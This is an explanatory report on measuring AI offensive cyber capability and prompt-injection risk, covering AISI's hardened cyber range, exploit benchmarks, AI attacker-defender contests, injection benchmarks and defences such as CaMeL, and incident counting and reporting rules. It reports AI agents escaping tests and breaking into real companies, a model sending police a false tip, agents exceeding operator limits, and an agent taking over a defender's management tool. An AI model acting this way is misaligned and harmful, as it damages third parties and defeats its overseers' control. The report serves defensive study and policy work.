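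Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on its machines. AISI's only instruction to the models was to gain administrative control of the research domain, and it did not plant a route for them to find. Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

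The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. For example, a mistake in a router's settings let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they did not have to break into the outward-facing machines first, though they still had no passwords. The result therefore mostly measures what a model can do after an attacker has a foothold in the network. AISI plans separate tests of gaining that foothold and using it. Real attackers often gain it with a stolen credential, so what a model can do afterwards matters on its own.

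No human or AI security team was watching. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which removed some obstacles but also some possible ways to break in.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. OpenAI says that with safeguards on, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models may make safeguards matter less, because users can run these models without a provider's filters. In an AISI comparison reported by The Decoder, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about seven months on an easier range. If that gap held, anyone could download a model with Astra's skills by the middle of 2027, though AISI cautioned that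 its comparison did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps.

### The easier range in April

The easier range, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended company network with a planted attack route of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete the route, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

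A later version of Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few runs, the rise from three successes to six could easily be due to chance. The later version also solved an industrial control range that no earlier model had completed, which is better evidence of improvement.

AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, but as a rough comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones and never solved Zero Energy. Both Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy, which therefore looks like a real jump in ability, even allowing for the head start, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too.

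### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were working on when they broke into Hugging Face, tests one step of an attack, whereas a cyber range tests a whole attack. Its tasks are built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. The agent receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn the flaw into an exploit that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a secret flag. A second agent then checks that the first used the intended flaw.

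Wang and colleagues first switched off the standard defences that make such flaws hard to exploit, such as placing a program at unpredictable memory addresses. They then repeated the solved tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Solved with defences off | Solved again with defences on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models | 4 to 15 each | 0 |

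The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. These defences are old and widely used, so the number of exploits that got past them is more worrying than the larger numbers in the first column.

These scores also understate what an attacker could do, because they count only exploits of the assigned flaw, and an attacker can use any flaw that works. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags, but in 90 cases it had exploited a different flaw from the one it was given. However, the agent starts with a known flaw, and finding one is often much of an attacker's work.

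Newer models score far higher. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, or about 380 tasks. The same page shows that such benchmarks age quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on another benchmark, ExploitBench, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The model may have known some of the older flaws from its training, or the newer ones may be harder.

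Irregular, the company behind the exercises from which Claude escaped, tested GPT-6 Astra on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges but none in the hardest tier, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of difficulty.

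In one small test, Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5. The filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent had used any tools, and the rest got no further than reconnaissance. But the researchers used their ordinary prompt and, unlike the group behind the espionage case Anthropic reported in 2025, did not try to disguise the work.

### Networks with an active defender

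Few experiments include an active defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender that could change settings, watch for intrusions and respond to them.

| Network | Attacker alone | With an AI defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research networks of 6 and 30 machines | Captured every flag | Captured none, against the best defensive setup |
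| Military-style network | Took over all 16 machines | Took over none |
| Company network | Took over most machines | Took over 45% fewer, about three times more slowly |

Other results were worse for the defenders. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but it failed to replace passwords and locked itself out, so the attacker still took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

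Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller model, so they deserve credit for reporting that failure. In a follow-up, *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 more contests with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. It compromised the company network in all ten attempts but won none of the ten on the military network.

That split suggests that a network's layout matters more than who defends it, but limited time may explain part of the split. The attacker had about five and a half hours in each contest. Earlier, without a defender, an AI attacker needed about 4 hours to take over the company network fully and 48 for the military one. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the results, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans. That is plausible for Opus 4.6,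 but GPT-6 Astra kept making progress on Zero Energy for a median of more than 42 hours.

In eight of the ten company contests, the attacker took over the defender's tool for managing machines and used it to send commands. A company can reduce this risk by giving its security tools separate credentials and a separate network, so that an attacker who steals an ordinary administrator's password cannot reach them.

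### How an injection test works

A test of prompt injection needs a user's task, an attacker's task and a simulated environment. Suppose the furniture importer's assistant has to list unpaid invoices. The tester hides an instruction in one invoice to forward the list to an outside address. Afterwards, software checks whether the list is correct and whether the simulated mailbox contains a message sending it to that address.

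The tester has to record both whether the assistant completes the user's task and whether it obeys the hidden instruction. An assistant that refuses to open invoices will never obey the instruction, but it is useless. Another assistant may write a perfect list and also forward it as the attacker wanted, and the user may notice nothing.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines 97 user tasks of this kind, covering email, banking, travel and workplace chat, with attackers' tasks to make 629 test cases. It became a widely used benchmark, but its original attacks use fixed wording, so a defence can score well by recognising that wording.

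### Attackers who adapt

Testing an agent against a fixed attack can understate the risk. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, reported its tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After the institute's testers developed new attacks for that model, the rate rose to 81%.

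In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. The researchers let attackers, either automated searches or people, see how each attempt had failed and revise it. The revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

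Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's 2026 experiments showed that newer models have not removed the gap. A rate measured with fixed attacks is therefore best read as the risk from careless attackers.

An adaptive test can also overstate how easily a real attack would succeed. Researchers often get thousands of attempts and see the agent's answer each time, while an attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may never learn what it did. Attackers have a better chance against a product that anyone can buy and test privately, as someone using EchoLeak could have done with Copilot.

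### Repeated attempts

A low success rate protects less than it seems to if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% each, 100 attempts give

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In practice, an attacker's attempts are not independent of each other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which an attacker had one, ten or a hundred tries. The middle column shows the success rates we would expect if the tries were independent, calculated from the one-try rate.

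| Attempts | If independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The measured rate rises much more slowly because some situations are harder to attack than others. If attacks never work in 37% of situations and work 7.5% of the time in the rest, the average success rate is 4.7% for one try, and the formula predicts 34% after ten tries and 63% after a hundred, very close to the measurements. Other mixtures would fit as well, so this doesn't prove that any situation is completely safe, but it does explain why repeating a failed attack for the hundredth time adds so little to the success rate.

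CAISI found the same pattern in AgentDojo. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to nearly 100%.

Outside a laboratory, attempts depend on one another for other reasons too. Later attempts may be more likely to succeed if the attacker learns from failures, or may never arrive if a defender notices the early ones and blocks the sender. A message that works against one company's assistant will often work against every other customer of the same product, so an attacker with a thousand possible victims may care most about how long it takes to find one such message.

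### Training and filters, or limits on what the agent can do

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues compared several defences for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against one fixed attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 86% | 67% | 28% |
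| Filter that looks for injections | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Choosing the tools before reading any outside text | 73% | 56% | 7% |

The filter and the early choice of tools stopped about the same share of attacks, but the filter disrupted the user's work far more because it often mistook harmless text for an attack. Modern filters probably make this mistake less often. Choosing tools early has a more lasting advantage, because an agent that has given up access to its email tool can't send an email whatever it reads, while new wording can get past a filter, as it did in EchoLeak.

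Choosing tools early fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, or when the attacker's task needs the same tools as the user's. The two tasks needed the same tools in 17% of AgentDojo's cases.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that deals with part of this problem. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads outside text, but it has no tools and can only return pieces of data, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a policy. If the importer asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the policy can forbid payment to any account number that came from an email.

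CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same system without it. It also uses nearly three times as many text tokens, which may be a bigger drawback than the lower completion rate for a company with heavy use.

The number of attempts hardly matters under CaMeL, because an action that the policy forbids is blocked every time. But an attacker who finds a gap in the policy may succeed every time. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if a rule asks users for permission too often, they will again grow tired and approve requests without checking them. CaMeL also doesn't stop the second model from copying a false statement into a summary, because that breaks no policy.

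A company can use both approaches. A better-trained model leaves fewer attacks for the policy to block, and it also helps with misleading text, which a policy can't detect. But the adaptive studies are a strong reason not to give an agent dangerous permissions just because its model scored well. The 7-point loss with CaMeL has been measured, whereas a filter's protection depends on attackers who have not yet tried to get past it.

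### From the laboratory to a monitored network

Zero Energy shows that a model can find its way through a well-designed network. It does not show whether the model would finish before somebody noticed. Suppose that defenders need T hours on average to find and remove an intruder, with the same chance of success in every hour. An attack that takes t hours then finishes first with probability

e^(−t/T)

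The table uses the median times for the two Astra models and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes.

| Time to finish | Removal takes 8 hours on average | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42.6 hours | 0.5% | 17% | 55% |
| 15.4 hours | 15% | 53% | 81% |
| 5.3 hours | 52% | 80% | 93% |

The newer model's speed therefore matters as much as its perfect score. A company that removes intruders within a day on average would stop five in six attacks at GPT-6 Astra's pace, but fewer than half at GPT-6.2 Astra's. Hugging Face took about two days to cut off OpenAI's agents, although its tools had detected some of their activity.

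These percentages could be too high or too low. The models had no reason to avoid detection on Zero Energy, and their experiments might have set off alarms early in a monitored network. An attacker trying to stay hidden would probably need longer. But an attacker can move on to another company. At $168 a run and a 15% chance each, one success would cost about $1,150 on average, and less if failed runs ended early.

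Real networks are also easier than Zero Energy in some respects, because they have old software, forgotten accounts and employees who open attachments. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but told organisations that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Most attackers evidently don't need a model that can do original research. AISI's result is more relevant to companies that have already fixed the familiar weaknesses and relied on that to keep intruders out.

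Injection success rates are even harder to apply to a real business, because the risk also depends on how many attacks arrive. If the importer's assistant received one attack a week, and each had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 41%. Nobody knows how many attacks a business like this receives, and the damage from one success depends on the assistant's permissions.

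KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, after Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install updates within hours. Both measures make it harder to get in. Going by the table, anything that shortens T helps against an attacker who is already inside. One example is letting the person on call at night disconnect a machine without waiting for a manager.

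## Incident counts and surveys

Several organisations count incidents involving AI, but they count different things, and none of their totals comes close to the number of attacks.

### Three collections and their rules

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the ones that concern AI. An event is an "incident" if AI led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It is a "hazard" if AI could plausibly have led to such harm. The page gives two daily averages for incidents and hazards combined, about 10 and about 30, or roughly 3,700 and 11,000 a year. Most of these are probably not attacks,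 since the monitor also covers subjects such as self-driving cars and facial recognition.

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit published reports, which editors group into one record per event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, require that a specific event caused or nearly caused harm, and that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI system. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a malfunctioning robot. An event usually doesn't qualify if the robot shuts itself down. The records describe alleged harms, and the editors do not investigate every claim.

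Academic catalogues are narrower. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 studies and incidents in which an attacker's prompt acts like malware, for example by hiding in an assistant's memory or copying itself into outgoing emails. It divides such attacks into seven stages. The paper reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in its abstract, but at least 15 in its introduction. Its table supports the higher figure, with 22 rows that have four or more stages.

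| Source | What gets in | Period | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD monitor | News events in which AI caused or could cause harm | Continuous, with the current method since November 2024 | About 10 or 30 a day |
| AI Incident Database | Submitted reports of a specific harm or near harm | Continuous | The guide gives no total |
| Brodt and colleagues | Prominent prompt-based attacks, including demonstrations | February 2023 – January 2026 | 36 |

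Almost all of Brodt and colleagues' cases are demonstrations by researchers. In the case they describe as the first real financial loss, somebody persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. But Freysa was a public game in which players paid to try this, so its owners had invited the attack.

### The same events under different rules

The incident count for the break-ins by Claude models during Anthropic's hacking tests depends on the counting rules. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* labels them a single "AI Incident" with economic and reputational harm, while Anthropic counts four incidents in seven runs. The OECD record, which a language model wrote, covers three organisations and leaves out the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August.

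The break-ins should also qualify under the AI Incident Database's rules, because the models left the test and did real damage. The guide lets editors create one record for the whole episode, a separate record for each victim, or both. Brodt and colleagues would exclude the break-ins even with a later cut-off date, because nobody used a prompt to attack the models.

The rules give different results for other cases in the report. The table shows how they would probably apply.

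| Event | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database | Brodt and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's break-ins, 2026 | Incident (actual label) | One or more incidents | Not counted |
| EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, 2025 | Hazard | An "issue", not an incident | Counted, with four stages |
| Apparent flood against ChatGPT, 2023 | Doubtful | Normally excluded | Not counted |

No event would clearly count as an incident in all three, so a difference between their totals can't show that one kind of attack is more common than another.

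### Missing victims and extra entries

A victim who never notices an attack cannot report it. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two independent lists. If one list has a cases, the other has b and m appear on both, the total is roughly

a × b / m

If one list has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 20 are on both, the estimated total is 60, so ten incidents would be missing from both lists. The method works badly here because the lists are not independent. A famous case is likely to be on both, which makes the estimate too low, and an attack that nobody noticed cannot be on either. Some lists also share their data. MIT's *Incident view*, for instance, analyses reports from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

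Incident trackers can also make the opposite error and count one event several times. The OECD collects articles about an event for four days and warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. This matters for break-ins because important details often come out months later. An event's consequences can also get separate entries. The *AI Security Incident Tracker*, kept by the security vendor PointGuard AI, has separate entries for the malicious LiteLLM release in March 2026, the breach at Mercor and the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, although each apparently helped to cause the next.

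The same list mixes demonstrations with real attacks. Seven of its eight entries for August 2026 describe flaws or researchers' demonstrations. The proportion varies a lot, and was only one in six in the first three weeks of October. PointGuard AI gives one set of laboratory attacks a severity score of 7.3, slightly above the 7.2 for Claude's break-ins into real companies.

Some of the tracker's entries are ordinary security failures at AI companies, such as Anthropic's accidental release of Claude Code's source code through a packaging error. Atherton and McGregor's guide would probably exclude that release, because an AI company's involvement is not enough to qualify. The LiteLLM theft would also be a doubtful case under their test, since the malware would have worked much the same way in a package unrelated to AI.

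Well-known companies are over-represented too, because the OECD's monitor depends on news coverage, and a break-in by a famous model gets more coverage than a stolen key at a little-known company. Even so, well-known companies don't always disclose incidents unprompted. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google disclosed break-ins by its Gemini model at three companies only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. The break-ins happened in May 2026, during an outside laboratory's test, and the public learned of them in September.

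### Outages and costs

Outages are almost certainly undercounted compared with data theft, because some of the rules for counting incidents exclude them. Atherton and McGregor leave out routine downtime, however many users it affects, unless it causes something worse, such as an interruption to emergency care or a large financial loss. An attack that stopped a chatbot for a day might therefore not appear in the database.

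The other lists also include few denial-of-service attacks. Brodt and colleagues' table gives some form of data theft as the result in 20 of its 36 cases and mentions denial of service in only one. Between late March and late October 2026, PointGuard AI's tracker lists a flaw that could exhaust a model server's memory, but no attack that took a model service offline. Such attacks may be rare, but these lists can't show how many outages are missing.

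The case is weaker for attacks that run up a victim's bill. The AI Incident Database counts financial loss as harm, and Intrinsec classifies 3 of its 20 real-world incidents as excessive use or hijacked model access. PointGuard AI's list includes the October 2026 theft of API keys stored in OpenCode Console, a service for users of a coding agent. About 1.4% of the service's users had keys exposed, and some found overnight charges of more than $1,000. A daily cap on each key would have limited the loss.

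Cost attacks are probably still undercounted. Privacy laws often require a company to tell people when their personal data is stolen, but a company that only receives a large bill can ask its provider for a refund and tell no one else.

### Surveys and growth percentages

Surveys can reach victims who never disclose an attack publicly, but their results depend heavily on which organisations they include. In the 2025 edition of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 13% of organisations said they had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 600 organisations for IBM, which sells security products. All of them had recently had a data breach of some kind, so the share among all companies is presumably much lower.

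Another 8% did not know whether it had happened to them, so the share within the sample could be anywhere from 13% to 21%. IBM also reported that 97% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Judging whether missing controls contribute to breaches also requires the share among organisations that had no AI breach. If 95% of those lacked the controls too, the difference would be negligible.

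Growth percentages from security vendors need even more care. Suppose a vendor detects an attack whenever it reaches one of its sensors. The number it records is roughly

attacks per sensor × number of sensors

If a vendor grows from 200 customers to 500 and each customer receives as many attacks as before, its attack count rises by 150%. The vendor can avoid this by publishing attacks per customer or by following the same customers in both years. Better detection software also raises the count, and this is harder to correct for unless the vendor reruns the new software on the old data.

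Small numbers can also produce large percentages by chance. If 12 incidents fall at random into two years, there is about a 7% chance that at least nine fall in the second, which a press release could call a rise of 200% or more. A vendor that tracks ten separate kinds of attack, each with 12 incidents, has a better than even chance of finding at least one such rise:

1 − 0.927¹⁰ ≈ 53%

Brodt and colleagues list 3 cases from 2023, 12 from 2024 and 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The count quadrupled from 2023 to 2024, but they selected prominent cases, and more researchers were looking for such attacks by 2024. Their finding that attacks have gained stages is better supported, because the 2023 cases had at most three stages and several later ones had five, but it mainly describes what researchers have learned to demonstrate.

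Shares of news coverage can mislead in the opposite direction. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, and compares each theme's share of the coverage. If the share for cyberattacks fell from 10% to 8% while total coverage doubled, the number of reports of cyberattacks would still rise by 60%.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

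Mandatory reports could avoid some of these problems, but the existing duties are narrow.

| Rule | Deadline | What developers report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same incidents as in California |
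| US federal guidance of October 2026 | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses |

The EU duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance is not binding. They consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

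OpenAI did report that intrusion to the EU's AI Office. It filed no official report on the RubyGems flood, according to a Commission spokesperson in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), though some accounts call these inquiries investigations. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Act exempts research, so the companies may argue that it does not cover their internal tests.

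In the United States, no federal law clearly requires developers to report such break-ins. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the state laws may not apply either. Three of the laws' four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers would often need to finish investigating an incident before they knew whether they had to report it. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI break-out has clearly met the definition so far.

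The federal guidance is broader but voluntary. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody asked for and gets past its operator's limits, even if no outsider is harmed. An Anthropic model did something similar when it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website instead of a practice copy. Actions that result mainly from an attacker's prompt injection don't count as control incidents, so even full compliance would not show how often agents obey hidden instructions.

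General privacy and cybersecurity laws can also require a hacked company to report the attack, whether or not AI was involved. Those reports help to count AI-related attacks only if the authorities ask about AI and publish the answers.

### Figures that reports could supply

Most incident counts omit the number of runs or agents that the developer searched, which would be the most useful figure to add. Anthropic's first review is one of the few that include it. Without that number, a developer that searches carefully and finds four incidents looks worse than one that never searches. A duty to report known incidents may discourage developers from searching unless regulators also require searches.

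If reports gave separate dates for the event, its discovery and the notification, they could also show how long incidents go unnoticed. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Hoefer reports that Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the discovery, and a notification deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part.

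The distinction also explains why two sources give different delays for an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian Medicare statistics website. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, while PointGuard AI gives 84 days. Fischer and Presta count from OpenAI's discovery of the break-in, and PointGuard AI probably counts from the break-in itself. If every incident took 84 days to become public, a count made on 31 December would miss every incident after 8 October, and attacks would seem to have stopped then.

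Developers may hesitate to give such details because a candid report could help someone sue them. The Commission has tried to reassure them that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. That would protect the companies, but outsiders could no longer check whether two reports described the same event.

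None of the AI-specific duties would cover the furniture importer if a thief used its API key or a planted puzzle raised its bill. Providers are better placed to count such cases. They could publish how many keys they revoke as stolen each year, out of how many in use, and how much they refund. These figures would show how common known thefts are and what they cost, but would leave out thefts that nobody noticed.
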